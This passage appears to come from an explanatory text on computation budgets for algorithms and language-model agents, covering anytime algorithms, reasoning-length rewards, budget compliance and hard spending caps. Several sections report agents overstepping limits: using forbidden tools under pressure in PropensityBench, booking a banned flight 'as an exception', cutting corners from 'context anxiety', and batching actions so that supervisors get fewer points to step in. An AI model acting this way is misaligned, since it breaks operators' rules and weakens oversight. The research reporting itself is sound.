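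An agent that runs procedures in order of quality has an answer ready for most of its running time. *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning* (Dean and Boddy, 1988) introduced the name "anytime algorithm" for a method that can stop at any point and return a result whose usefulness depends on how long it has run. The method's performance profile is a function Q(t) that gives the quality of the answer available at time t. For the three procedures above, Q is zero for the first 2 seconds, 0.2 until second 7 and 0.5 after that.

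An agent needs a performance profile to apply the stopping rule to a whole method. If it knows Q and the loss from delay, it can find when the difference between them is largest, as the intensive-care system does. A hard cap also does less damage to an anytime algorithm, because the work done before the cap still yields an answer.

Many useful methods can't return an answer whenever someone asks for one. *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes interruptible algorithms, which can do this, from contract algorithms, which must be given their running time at the start. A contract algorithm uses that time to set parameters such as search depth. If it is given an hour, it may have no answer after 55 minutes, and it may not be able to use an extra hour.

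An agent can make any contract algorithm interruptible by running it repeatedly with longer and longer time limits and keeping the last finished answer. Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein proposed doubling the limit each time (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on). The agent then needs at most four times as long to get an answer as good as if it had known the deadline in advance.

After n runs, the total time used is 1 + 2 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 2ⁿ − 1. Suppose the interruption comes during run n + 1, or just as it ends. The time t is then at most 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1, and the last run to finish had length 2ⁿ⁻¹. Since

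t ≤ 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 < 4 × 2ⁿ⁻¹,

the last finished run was longer than t/4. An interruption at minute 31, just before the 16-minute run would have delivered its answer, leaves the agent with the answer from the 8-minute run. On a machine four times as fast, the interruptible version is always at least as good as a contract algorithm that knew the deadline from the start.

No other schedule on one processor improves on four, as Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999), in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms*, proved. Bernstein and colleagues give an argument that covers this case. Let Tₖ be the total time after k runs, and suppose a schedule guarantees a factor of R. Just before run k + 2 finishes, the best available answer comes from run k + 1, which had length Tₖ₊₁ − Tₖ. The guarantee therefore requires

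Tₖ₊₂ ≤ R(Tₖ₊₁ − Tₖ).

The growth ratio Pₖ is Tₖ₊₁/Tₖ. Dividing both sides by Tₖ₊₁ gives Pₖ₊₁ ≤ R(1 − 1/Pₖ). If the growth ratio ever stays the same or rises from one run to the next, then R ≥ P²/(P − 1), where P is the earlier of the two ratios. If it falls every time, it approaches a limit, and the same bound holds with P equal to that limit. P²/(P − 1) is smallest at P = 2, where it equals 4, so R is at least 4. Tripling the run length each time would give a factor of 4.5.

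More processors reduce the factor. Bernstein and colleagues prove that the best possible value for m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten. The extra processors save clock time but not computation. Two processors working until time t use 2t of processor time to match a run of length t/2.6, which is a factor of 5.2 in computation, compared with 4 for one processor. An operator with a limited compute budget therefore does better with one processor, though the work takes longer.

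The same doubling trick gives a looser and more practical version of bounded optimality. A program is *asymptotically bounded-optimal* if there is a constant k such that, in every sufficiently complex environment, the program on a machine k times as fast (or with k times the memory) does at least as well in the worst case as any other program on the original machine. Russell and Subramanian modelled this on how computer scientists compare sorting methods, ignoring constant factors in speed. They speed up the machine instead of giving the program more time because the program controls its own running time and the environment can change while it computes.

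They then build a program that is asymptotically bounded-optimal for a family of time pressures at once, by running the best program for a deadline of 1 second, then for 2, 4, 8 and so on. With the three procedures above, it runs nothing at first, then the 2-second procedure twice, then the 7-second one. On a machine four times as fast, it has the 0.7 answer after 2.75 seconds, and at every moment it is at least as good as the best program for the uncertain deadline on the original machine. To stop, the program still needs either a warning that the deadline has come or a quality level at which to finish.

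### Language models that ration their own thinking

A language model can write out intermediate reasoning, a chain of thought, before it answers. Each token of reasoning is a computation in the classical sense, because it costs something and may change the answer. De Sabbata and colleagues used this parallel to train models with a reward based on the value of computation:

reward = log P(correct answer | question, reasoning) − log P(correct answer | question) − γ × (tokens of reasoning).

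The difference between the two logarithms measures how much the reasoning raised the model's probability of giving the correct answer, and γ, which the researchers set to 0.1, is the penalty for each token. For each training question the model wrote four chains of reasoning. The researchers kept the chains with above-average reward, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle five times. They called the method RaM and compared it with STaR, an earlier method that keeps chains of any length if they lead to correct answers.

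On four sets of science, common-sense, mathematics and logic questions, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B averaged 63.5% accuracy with 146 tokens of reasoning after training with RaM, against 61.9% with 215 tokens after STaR. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B reached 50.1% with 171 tokens after RaM, against 47.4% with 223 after STaR. The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so only the saving in tokens is a firm result. The 3B model also cut its reasoning by up to half on questions it could already answer without reasoning, which suggests that RaM taught it to adapt the length of its reasoning to the question and not merely to write less.

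The model learned to reason briefly about easy questions, much as a bounded-optimal chess program might always search to a certain depth. Once trained, it does this without calculating the value of further reasoning. The reward penalized resource use and had the weaknesses of any such penalty. In particular, it had no term for how much an answer matters, so the model learned the same trade-off between tokens and accuracy for every question.

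*BOSS* (Chang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) leaves the model unchanged and has the program that calls it decide how much to compute. Each question has a hard cap on tokens, counting both those the model reads and those it writes. After each attempted solution, the program returns an answer if one clearly dominates the attempts so far, or requests another attempt if recent ones are still producing new answers. If new answers stop appearing but the attempts still disagree, the program uses the remaining tokens to have the model compare the competing answers in pairs.

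Before every call, the program adds the length of the prompt to the longest reply it will allow and makes the call only if the total fits within the remaining token budget. Suppose the cap is 4,000 tokens, each prompt takes 200 and the model may write up to 1,024. If each reply takes 600 tokens, four attempts use 3,200. A fifth would probably fit in the remaining 800, but it could need 1,224, so the program doesn't start it. The program therefore stays under the cap on every run but leaves some tokens unused.

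With Llama-3.1-8B and a cap of 4,000 tokens, BOSS averaged 60.5% over four sets of reasoning questions. Adaptive-Consistency, which samples answers until they agree, scored 58.6%, and a fixed split of the budget between attempts and comparisons scored 59.3%. BOSS had the highest accuracy in 22 of 24 combinations of model, question set and cap. The most informative test kept the attempted answers the same and changed only the way of choosing among them. Taking the most common answer gave 58.4%, and BOSS's comparisons gave 60.5%. The improvement is modest, but it comes entirely from using leftover tokens better.

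Agents that use tools face a longer sequence of such choices. *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, March 2026) proposes a tree search for agents that answer questions by looking up several facts in turn. Each node of the tree is a partial line of investigation. After every step, the agent's own language model acts as a critic and scores how much the step added. It scores progress because models tend to be overconfident when they judge the overall state of the work. The agent then goes deeper if the step helped and tries something different if it added nothing.

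The agent chooses which node to expand next based partly on its remaining budget, so it explores widely at first and increasingly favors the highest-value nodes as the budget runs out. Let r be the fraction of tool calls or tokens remaining, whichever is smaller. The chance of choosing a node with value v is proportional to v^(1/r). If two nodes have values 0.8 and 0.4, the agent picks the better one 67% of the time with its full budget, 80% with half left, 94% with a quarter left, and 99.9% with a tenth left.

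On four sets of multi-step questions, the method with a small budget beat parallel sampling with four times the budget. In parallel sampling, the agent makes several independent attempts. Li and colleagues also prove that the search reaches an answer with high probability within a finite budget, but not that the answer is right. They track usage less strictly than BOSS does, counting the tokens the model writes and the tool calls that succeed but not the tokens the model reads, which can be the larger share in a long run.

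### What the stopping rule does for safety

An agent that follows the stopping rule has no reason to seek more computation than it uses, unlike a maximizer under a cap. This is reassuring only to the extent that the agent's estimates are sound, and only if it puts the same penalty on computation as the operator does.

As in the effort model, the agent also computes longer when the stakes are higher. In the two-plan example, if the objective mistakenly valued the 100-point task at a million points, the average number of simulations would rise from 1 to 45, and the theory gives no reason to call this excessive.

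A deeper problem is that the rule limits only the agent's thinking, not its actions. When the agent stops computing, it carries out whichever action it has found that best serves its objective. If Mickey's broom were penalized for computing, it might soon conclude that bursting a water main fills the cauldron most reliably, stop deliberating and burst it. The rule even discourages the thinking that could prevent this. The broom's objective ignores the floor, so no discovery about the floor can change its choice, and checking for a flood uses compute with no benefit under that objective. An efficient agent with an incomplete objective therefore skips such checks first.

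Urgency makes this worse. When delay does more harm, an agent is right to use cruder methods and default rules, as the intensive-care example shows. An objective that overstates the harm of delay would also push the agent towards these methods, so it would act after little thought in cases where its designers had told it that a great deal was at stake.

Bounded optimality also doesn't limit what a program does to the rest of the world. Its only bound is the machine M, and it selects whichever program on M gets the best results. If the environment includes servers for rent, the bounded-optimal program for a laptop may do nearly all of its computing on them.

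## How well language-model agents keep to a budget they are told about

An operator can tell a language model how much computation it may use, instead of pricing computation or relying on the agent's own estimate of what more thinking is worth. The model may be given the limit once in its prompt, shown a running count as it works, or trained with a lower reward for exceeding the limit. These are soft limits, which hold only if the model keeps to them.

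### A limit in the prompt

The simplest way to give a model a budget is to add a sentence to the prompt stating it. *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, with a word problem about the total length of a week's activities. The model wrote 258 tokens when told to think step by step and given no limit, 86 when told to use fewer than 50, and 157 when told to use fewer than 10. All three answers were correct.

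The model exceeded both limits, and it wrote nearly twice as much text under the tighter one as under the looser one. Han and colleagues call this "token elasticity" and saw it again on college mathematics questions, with GPT-4o-mini and another model, Yi-Lightning. They attribute it to models returning to their usual length when they can't meet a limit.

The 50-token limit still cut the output by two-thirds. A prompted limit seems to work when the model can nearly meet it, and the limit a model can nearly meet differs from question to question. Han and colleagues therefore had the model estimate how many tokens a question needed and then put the estimate in the prompt. This reduced output by 67% on average and lowered accuracy by less than 3%. *SelfBudgeter* (2025) uses a reward to train the model to write down a token budget before it answers and then keep to it. Because the model chooses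 the budget in both methods, they suit an operator who wants shorter answers but not one who has a fixed budget.

### Running counts

An agent works through many steps, and stating a limit at the start doesn't show it how much it has used so far. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds a running count of tool calls to agents that answer hard questions by searching the web and opening pages. Before the first step, the agent reads a short guide on how to use its tools when the budget is high or low. After every tool result, the program adds a few lines listing how many calls of each kind the agent has used and how many remain.

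The table gives results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. The allowance applies separately to searches and to pages opened.

| Allowance per tool | Running count | Correct answers | Searches made | Pages opened | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 10.3% | 7.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 10.5% | 13.8 | 1.3 | 8.0 cents |
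| 100 | No | 12.6% | 14.2 | 1.4 | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 1.1 | 6.8 cents |

Without the count, raising the allowance from 30 to 100 hardly changed how much the agent searched. It stopped with most of its allowance unused, either because it had an answer that seemed good enough or because it was stuck. With the count, the agent did as well on an allowance of 10 as it had on 100 without it. Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison at an allowance of 100 with three models and three sets of questions. The count raised accuracy in all nine combinations, by 1.0 to 2.6 percentage points, although several of these gains are no larger than the variation between runs.

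The count helped the agent mainly by encouraging it to use more. With the same allowance of 10, the agent made more searches, opened nearly twice as many pages and cost about 30% more per question when it could see its count. The model treated the stated allowance partly as a target, so an operator who quotes a generous budget as a precaution may get more activity than one who quotes none. The experiment can't show whether the agent would have stopped at its limit, because the program ended each run when either allowance ran out.

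### Markers inside the model's reasoning

A count after each tool result doesn't help while a model is writing one long chain of reasoning. *BudgetThinker* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) puts the count into the text. The prompt states a token budget, and as the model writes, the program running it inserts a control token after each eighth of the budget to signal that 7/8 remains, then 6/8, and so on. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, a control token appears every 250 tokens. Because the control tokens stand for fractions, the same small set works for any budget.

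The model has to learn what the markers mean. Wen and colleagues first trained it on 41,000 worked solutions with markers already inserted. They set each solution's budget to its own length rounded up to the next multiple of 50, so the model saw only answers that finished just inside their limits. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model earned this reward for an answer of n tokens:

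reward = 0.7 × (1 if correct) + 0.15 × (1 if well formatted) + 0.15 × max(0, 1 − γ((B − n)/B)²).

Here γ is 1 for answers within the budget and 16 for answers over it, so the penalty is much steeper above the limit than below it. With B = 2,000, answers of 1,000 and 2,250 tokens both earn three-quarters of the length term, and an answer of 2,500 tokens or more earns none of it. The penalty is small compared with the reward for a correct answer. A correct answer that overruns by any amount still earns 0.85, while a wrong one that uses exactly 2,000 tokens earns 0.30. A model trained on this reward therefore does better to overrun whenever that makes the answer right.

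Wen and colleagues began training with budgets of 6,000 tokens, reduced them in stages to 2,000, and finished with a mixture. On 500 competition mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters then finished within its budget this often:

| Budget in tokens | Within budget, after the 6,000-token stage only | Within budget, after full training | Correct answers, after full training |
|---|---|---|---|
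| 2,000 | 47.0% | 79.8% | 81.6% |
| 4,000 | 67.8% | 95.4% | 84.8% |
| 6,000 | 76.2% | 95.0% | 85.8% |
| 10,000 | 85.6% | 97.2% | 87.4% |

Training made a large difference, but even afterwards the model overran the tightest budget on one problem in five. A version trained without the markers did worse, as did versions with markers at fixed intervals of 50 or 250 tokens. On AIME 2024, a much harder competition, the trained model was about as accurate as the original, which suggests that some problems need a long solution regardless of what the model is told about its budget.

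### Rewards that depend on the budget

Agents face a harder version of this problem, because one budget has to last for many steps. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (October 2026) trained agents to handle it in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. They used the 4- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3.5, a family of open models. Most of the tasks came from AppWorld, a simulated set of phone and computer apps that an agent operates by writing code. At every step the agent read its total and remaining budget in words, a device that Castellano and colleagues' theory also relies on.

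Telling the models their budget did not reliably keep them within it. With a budget of 36 steps, the untrained 9B model solved 37% of the tasks within budget and the 4B model 19%. With token budgets, the untrained 9B model overran on more than half of its attempts. Ordinary training, which rewarded success and ignored the budget, raised success but left compliance weak, even though those agents were given the same budget information.

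Lamb and colleagues then compared ten rewards that depend on the budget, several of which were used to train released models. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, learned from a fixed negative reward for overruns, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash from a penalty that rises with every token. The two simplest rewards both give 1 if the agent solves the task within budget and 0 if it stays within budget but fails. If the agent overruns, one gives 0 and the other gives −1.

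Suppose an agent is close to its limit with the task unfinished. It can stop and earn 0, or continue, with probability p of finishing in time. If finishing earns 1 and overrunning earns 0, continuing earns p on average, so the agent should always continue. If overrunning earns −1 instead, continuing earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the agent should stop unless it has a better than even chance of finishing in time.

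The trained agents differed as this predicts. The reward of −1 generally gave the highest compliance, but its rate of success within budget was on average 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 for the reward of 0. The smallest average gap, 2.9 points, came from a reward that combined a penalty based on the size of the overrun with a penalty for any overrun. Training adjusted the second penalty separately for each budget value, so the agent could not make up for overruns on tight budgets by staying under generous ones.

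Stopping every training run at the limit worked worse than letting runs go over and scoring those zero, because an agent that never sees what happens after the limit has less to learn from. No reward produced perfect compliance, but the best agents' budget-keeping carried over to budgets outside the training range and, without retraining, to a different set of personal-assistant tasks.

The agents trained on step budgets also learned to do more in each step. With a budget of 10 steps, they made up to about 1.9 app calls per step, compared with 1.5 to 1.6 with a budget of 32. The prompt had recommended this, and it is a sensible way to save steps, but it is also a mild case of an agent shifting its work from a limited resource to an unlimited one. Larger batches of calls give anyone supervising the agents fewer points at which to intervene.

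### Predicting what a task will need

An agent that keeps to its budget may still use all of it on a task it was never going to finish. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested in *BAGEN* whether agents can foresee this. They let an agent work without a limit and recorded each step and the resources it used. They then replayed the record to the same model one step at a time. At each step, the model had to give a range for the tokens or other resources it still needed, or declare the task impossible within the budget. Replaying the record kept the resources used for estimating separate from those used for the work.

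The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 Instant and Qwen3-235B. They worked on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, questions that need several searches, repairs to real software from the SWE-bench benchmark, and a simulated warehouse with limits on money, time and storage space.

Gemini's ranges in the warehouse were the most accurate, but they contained the true figure only 50.2% of the time. On software repairs, the models' ranges contained it between 6.5% and 44.3% of the time. Models that solved more tasks were only slightly better at predicting what the tasks would need. In all 20 combinations of model and task, underestimates outnumbered overestimates.

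On failed runs, the models still rated the task achievable more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget, and most of their warnings came in the last fifth of the run. Ending each run at the first declaration that the task was impossible would still have saved 64% of the tokens that GPT-5.2 Instant used on failed runs and 28% of those that Opus 4.7 used. It would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded.

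Training on examples raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at recognizing impossible tasks in Sokoban from 25.5% to about 90%. Giving precise ranges was harder to teach, and the share of ranges that contained the true figure rose from 10.5% to 47%. Agents trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their reward on another, so an operator would probably have to train the skill separately for each kind of work.

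### Finishing early and cutting corners

A model may also do worse work when it estimates that a limit is near. A well-known case involves the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once, which acts as a budget for one session. In 2025, engineers at Cognition, which makes a coding agent, noticed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept track of this limit. According to Fortune (2025), they saw it summarize its work and make quicker decisions as the limit approached. It sometimes cut corners or left tasks unfinished because it estimated that it was running out of space when it had plenty left.

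Anthropic saw the same behaviour, which engineers call "context anxiety". It usually handled a full context window with compaction, in which the program summarizes the earlier conversation and the same agent continues. This was not enough for Sonnet 4.5, so its engineers cleared the window and gave a new agent written notes on the state of the work. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* later cited these resets as an example of a workaround that can become outdated as models improve.

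Both accounts are engineers' observations, not controlled measurements, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurred or how much work it spoiled. They do show that a model can be too cautious because it underestimates its remaining budget. The models in Lin and colleagues' tests were mostly too optimistic, because they underestimated how much more they would need. An accurate external count, such as the one Liu and colleagues added, corrects an agent's error about how much budget is left but not its error about how much the task will take.

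### Breaking rules under pressure

A tight budget may also lead an agent to break rules that slow it down. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve models in 979 simulated scenarios from cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and the spread of AI systems beyond human control. In each scenario the agent had two tools for its task. One was safe, and the instructions forbade the other and described the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error that the agent could not fix, so the agent had to give up or break the rule.

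The researchers then sent up to twelve messages that applied increasing pressure and came from increasingly senior people. They used six kinds of pressure, two of which resemble a budget. Under time pressure, the deadline moved from more than six months away to less than an hour. Under resource deprivation, the agent's computing power, memory and remaining tool calls shrank until it had one call left. The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent used the forbidden tool at any point.

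| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, forbidden tool has a harmless-sounding name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of all twelve | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

All six kinds of pressure raised the score. The models knew the rule, since they answered correctly in over 99% of cases when asked whether they were allowed to use the tool.

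These figures probably overstate the effect of pressure alone. An agent under pressure had up to 156 turns in which to break the rule, with the safe tool failing throughout, while an agent without pressure had up to 12, so some of the increase could come from the extra chances. Many violations came immediately after a new message, which suggests that the messages mattered too, but separating the two causes would require a control group with 156 turns and no pressure.

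In *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, Jiang and Tang (2026) added strict rules to a medical scenario and to benchmarks for travel planning, web browsing and tool use, then recorded the share of rules that agents followed at each step. As pressure rose from low to high, that share fell from 71% to 55% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 47% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o's rate of reaching its goal rose from 61% to 69%, because the measure included goals reached by breaking rules. Gemini's rate of reaching its goal fell.

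In one case an agent had to get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 am without using air travel. It checked the trains, found that the fastest would arrive five hours late, and booked a flight "as an exception". Without the urgent wording, and with everything else the same, the agent replied that no permitted route existed. Asking GPT-4o to criticize its own plan before acting didn't help, and its rule-following fell slightly more than it had without that step. Hiding the signs of urgency from the part of the agent that makes plans reduced Gemini's fall from 22 percentage points to about 13, but GPT-4o's only from 17 to 15.

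This remedy conflicts with the methods for keeping an agent within budget, which show it how little it has left. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because both sets of researchers created pressure with urgent messages, and a plain count of remaining steps might not have the same effect. Their experiments don't settle whether it does, and they used models from 2024 and 2025, so they are weak evidence about the most capable models of late 2026.

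### What an operator can rely on

A stated budget can lower an agent's average use and help it plan, especially if the agent was trained on similar budgets and the limit is not too tight for the task. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will stay within the limit. If a model keeps to its limit 95% of the time, as Wen and colleagues' model did with 4,000 tokens, then 20 subagents with separate limits will all keep to them only about 36% of the time, assuming their overruns are independent. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) likewise conclude from token elasticity that prompting alone can't strictly enforce a budget, so something outside the model has to.

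An operator who enforces a cap can also tell the agent a somewhat smaller number, so that an agent that overruns a little still has room to finish. The number must not be so small that the model disregards it, as GPT-4o-mini did with 10 tokens. The operator can also ask the agent at intervals whether the task still looks achievable and stop the run if it says no. This wastes fewer tokens but abandons a few tasks that the agent could have finished.

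None of this helps with the agent that first led alignment researchers to think about limits, the enchanted broom that Mickey Mouse sets to work in *Fantasia*. The agents in these experiments overran their budgets because they misjudged a task or had never learned to act on the count. The broom would read the count accurately and carry on past the limit.

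## Enforcing a cap from outside the agent

A hard cap doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. The program that calls the model can check the budget before each request and stop sending requests when it runs out, so an agent that tries to continue gets no further replies. The cap holds only if the program tracks usage correctly and the agent has no other way to reach a model.

### Reserving the most a call can cost

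A call's exact cost is unknown until the reply is complete, but the program can calculate the maximum from the prompt and the longest reply it allows. BOSS does this when it decides whether to start another attempt. If the provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written, a call with a 14,000-token prompt and a 4,000-token reply limit costs at most $0.07 plus $0.10, or $0.17.

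The program keeps two running totals: S, the money already spent, and R, the money reserved for calls still in progress. For a cap of B, it handles each call as follows:

1. Estimate w, the most the call can cost.
2. If S + R + w ≤ B, add w to R and make the call. Otherwise refuse it.
3. When the reply arrives, subtract w from R and add the actual cost, c, to S.

The sum S + R can never exceed B, because step 2 refuses any call that would push it above B and step 3 replaces w with a cost that is no larger. Spending therefore stays within the cap at every moment.

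Suppose the cap is $1.00 and the agent has spent $0.82. Two subagents, A and B, each want to make a call that can cost $0.17.

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before either call | $0.82 | $0.00 | $0.18 |
| A asks for $0.17, and the program allows it | $0.82 | $0.17 | $0.01 |
| B asks for $0.17, and the program refuses | $0.82 | $0.17 | $0.01 |
| A's reply is 1,200 tokens long, so the call cost $0.10 | $0.92 | $0.00 | $0.08 |

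A can do almost nothing with the remaining 8 cents, because its next prompt includes the reply it has just received. Reading that prompt costs at least 7.6 cents, which leaves enough for a reply of about 160 tokens. A well-designed program would detect this one call earlier and use the last affordable call to have the agent record what it has finished and what remains.

The same procedure works for other resources. A cap on steps needs no estimate, because each step adds exactly one to the count. To cap time, the program sets a timeout on every command and starts a command only if its timeout is no longer than the time left.

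### Checking after the call

A simpler method is to add up the cost after each call and stop once the total reaches the cap. With $0.82 spent, this check allows any call, so a $0.40 call would bring the total to $1.22. The overshoot is the cost of the last call minus the budget that remained before it. This matters little when each call costs far less than the cap, but an agent's prompts grow as it works, so the call that exceeds the cap is often one of the most expensive.

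In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) compared the two methods on a retry loop, in which an agent keeps repeating a failed step. Each method ran 30 times with Claude Sonnet 4 and a 2-cent cap.

| Method | What it limits | When it checks | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph, limit of 20 | Steps | Before each step | 30 of 30 |
| CrewAI, limit of 5 | Steps | Before each step | 30 of 30 |
| AutoGen, limit of 4 | Turns between agents | Before each turn | 30 of 30 |
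| LangGraph with a cost monitor | Dollars | After each call | 30 of 30 |
| LiteLLM gateway | Dollars | After each call | 30 of 30 |
| Khan's program | Dollars | Before each call | 0 of 30 |

Khan included the limits on steps and turns because operators use them to bound spending, although they were never meant for that. In a second test, with three other models and a cap of about half a cent, spending under such limits exceeded the cap by as much as 1,395%.

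The perfect split in the table is weaker evidence than it looks. The models ran at a temperature of zero, the setting that makes replies least random, so 30 runs of one method were nearly the same run repeated, as Khan acknowledges. In a better test of 160 runs, at four temperatures and with two models, Khan's program never exceeded the cap or refused a call it should have allowed.

The advantage came from the timing of the check and the quality of the estimate, not from the software itself. A four-line Python counter using the same estimate also stayed within the cap in all 30 runs. Another Python version checked before each call, but its cruder estimate reserved too little, so it overspent with two providers.

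### Sixty-three overruns

The retry loop came from a catalogue that Khan built from the public issue trackers of 21 open-source projects for building agents. Each project had at least 1,000 GitHub stars, a rough measure of popularity, and either offered a budget setting or had an issue whose title mentioned runaway costs. Khan searched the trackers for terms such as "infinite loop" and "token limit" and kept 110 of 167 candidate reports. Of the 110 reports, 63 are confirmed overruns, 28 are acknowledgements by maintainers of a missing or broken limit, 14 are requests for a budget feature, and 5 are mixed.

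Khan sorted the 110 reports by cause. Retry loops were the largest group, with 27. Missing or misleading cost figures accounted for 22, prompts that kept growing for 13, frameworks without a usable spending limit for 12, and delegation to several subagents for 11. In one report, the component that monitored an agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens in a single call, so a check after the call would have come too late to prevent the overrun.

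A second person labelled the reports independently. The two raters agreed closely on whether a report was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). They agreed only moderately on the causes (kappa of 0.44), so the group sizes are approximate. The figure of 63 comes from a separate sorting by Khan and doesn't exactly match the labels the raters agreed on.

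The catalogue can't show how common overruns are, because Khan picked projects partly for having budget problems. A check on 20 popular projects, chosen without budget keywords, found apparently similar reports in 12 of them, though only one person did the labelling. Khan also remarks that nobody prevented any of the overruns before a user had paid for them, but a prevented overrun would rarely lead to a bug report, so few would appear in the catalogue.

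### Subagents that read the same balance

Checking the balance before each call doesn't by itself fix the fault in the 11 delegation reports. Suppose the program compares the balance with the cap before each call but records the cost only when the reply arrives. Subagents A and B both read a balance of $0.82 at the same moment. Adding $0.17 for either call gives $0.99, so both calls go ahead and the total can reach $1.16. With 20 subagents it could reach $4.22. The gap between checking and recording lasts as long as the call, often many seconds, so subagents that start together are likely to read the same balance.

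The remedy is to check the budget and reserve the money in one indivisible operation, usually with a lock that lets only one subagent run that code at a time. The program holds the lock only until the money is reserved, so the calls themselves can still run in parallel.

Khan tested this with three subagents that used Claude Haiku 4.5. The program estimated the cost of each call at 0.031 cents, and the actual cost was 0.023 cents.

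| How the subagents share the budget | Cap (thousandths of a cent) | Calls allowed | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One balance, updated after each call | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| One balance, with a lock and reservations | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares, fixed in advance | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares, fixed in advance | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

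The locked version was stricter than necessary. If the second subagent had waited for the first to settle instead of accepting a refusal, the total would have been 23 + 31 = 54 units, and its call would have fitted under the 60-unit cap. Splitting the cap equally gave each subagent 20 units, too few for a single call, so that arrangement stayed under the cap only because no calls ran.

The faulty version exceeds the cap only when three calls together use more than the cap allows, so it looks correct at any cap of 69 or more. A developer who tests with a high cap could miss the fault until somebody lowers the cap or adds a fourth subagent.

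Khan's own remedy uses Rust, a programming language whose compiler tracks which part of a program owns each piece of data. In Khan's design, each budget has exactly one owner. Splitting a budget replaces it with two smaller ones, and the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or uses it after handing it over. Three Rust versions of the faulty code all failed to compile. A correctly written lock gives the same result when the program runs, but a programmer can forget to include it. The compiler's protection covers only code written this way within one running program, and none of the 21 projects in the catalogue uses Rust.

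### Dividing a budget in advance

Splitting the budget before the subagents start removes the shared balance, but each subagent's share must still be chosen. *Agent Contracts*, by Ye and Tan, addresses this with a framework that gives every agent a contract setting out its task, resources, time limit and success criteria. An agent that delegates work issues smaller contracts, whose budgets may not add up to more than its own. The same rule applies when a subagent delegates further, so the total stays bounded at any depth.

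The delegating agent keeps 10% to 15% of the budget in reserve for coordination and surprises. It can divide the rest equally, in proportion to each part's estimated difficulty, or according to what the subagents request, with a ceiling on each request. For example, if the budget is $1.00, the reserve is 10%, and three parts are estimated to need work in the ratio 3:2:1, the subagents get $0.45, $0.30 and $0.15. If the first subagent finishes after spending $0.25, its unused $0.20 goes into the reserve, leaving $0.30 for any subagent that runs short.

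Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics, each handled by three agents in turn. No division of the budget broke the rule, but in one run an agent with an allowance of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it, because the monitor counted tokens after each action. Dividing a budget correctly doesn't limit actual use unless the system also enforces each agent's allowance before each call.

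A second experiment had a pair of agents write and review code for 70 programming problems, with and without a contract. With a contract, average use fell from 34,606 tokens to 3,461, and the success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The contract's 50,000-token cap can't explain much of the reduction in tokens, since average use was below it even without a contract. The contract also cut the permitted rounds of revision from six to three and told the agents how much of their budget was left, and the experiment doesn't separate these effects.

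Ye and Tan write that a contract can't stop one expensive call from breaking the budget, since its token use is unknown until it ends. Khan reports that Agent Contracts, tested alongside Khan's own program, did refuse calls in advance. The two accounts are compatible because a call's maximum cost can be known beforehand even when its exact cost can't, and Ye and Tan list a limit on reply length as a way to bound cost. In one of the comparisons, however, Khan had to bypass a part of the framework that kept failing and enforce the cap through separate code, so those refusals are weak evidence of how the framework would behave for its users.

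### When the estimate is too high

A program that reserves more than a call can cost never exceeds its budget, but it refuses some work that the budget could have covered. Khan's default estimate counts the bytes in the prompt instead of its tokens, which usually gives a larger number. For Anthropic's models, it doubles the result to guard against underestimates. In the worst test, which used complicated tool descriptions, Anthropic's own count was 1.88 times the undoubled estimate.

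Over 5,190 calls, the default estimate reserved an average of 6.2 times the actual cost, with a median of 2.5. An adaptive estimate lowered the median to 2.1. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the median close to 1 but added 0.9 to 1.7 seconds per call, or three to six minutes over a 200-call run.

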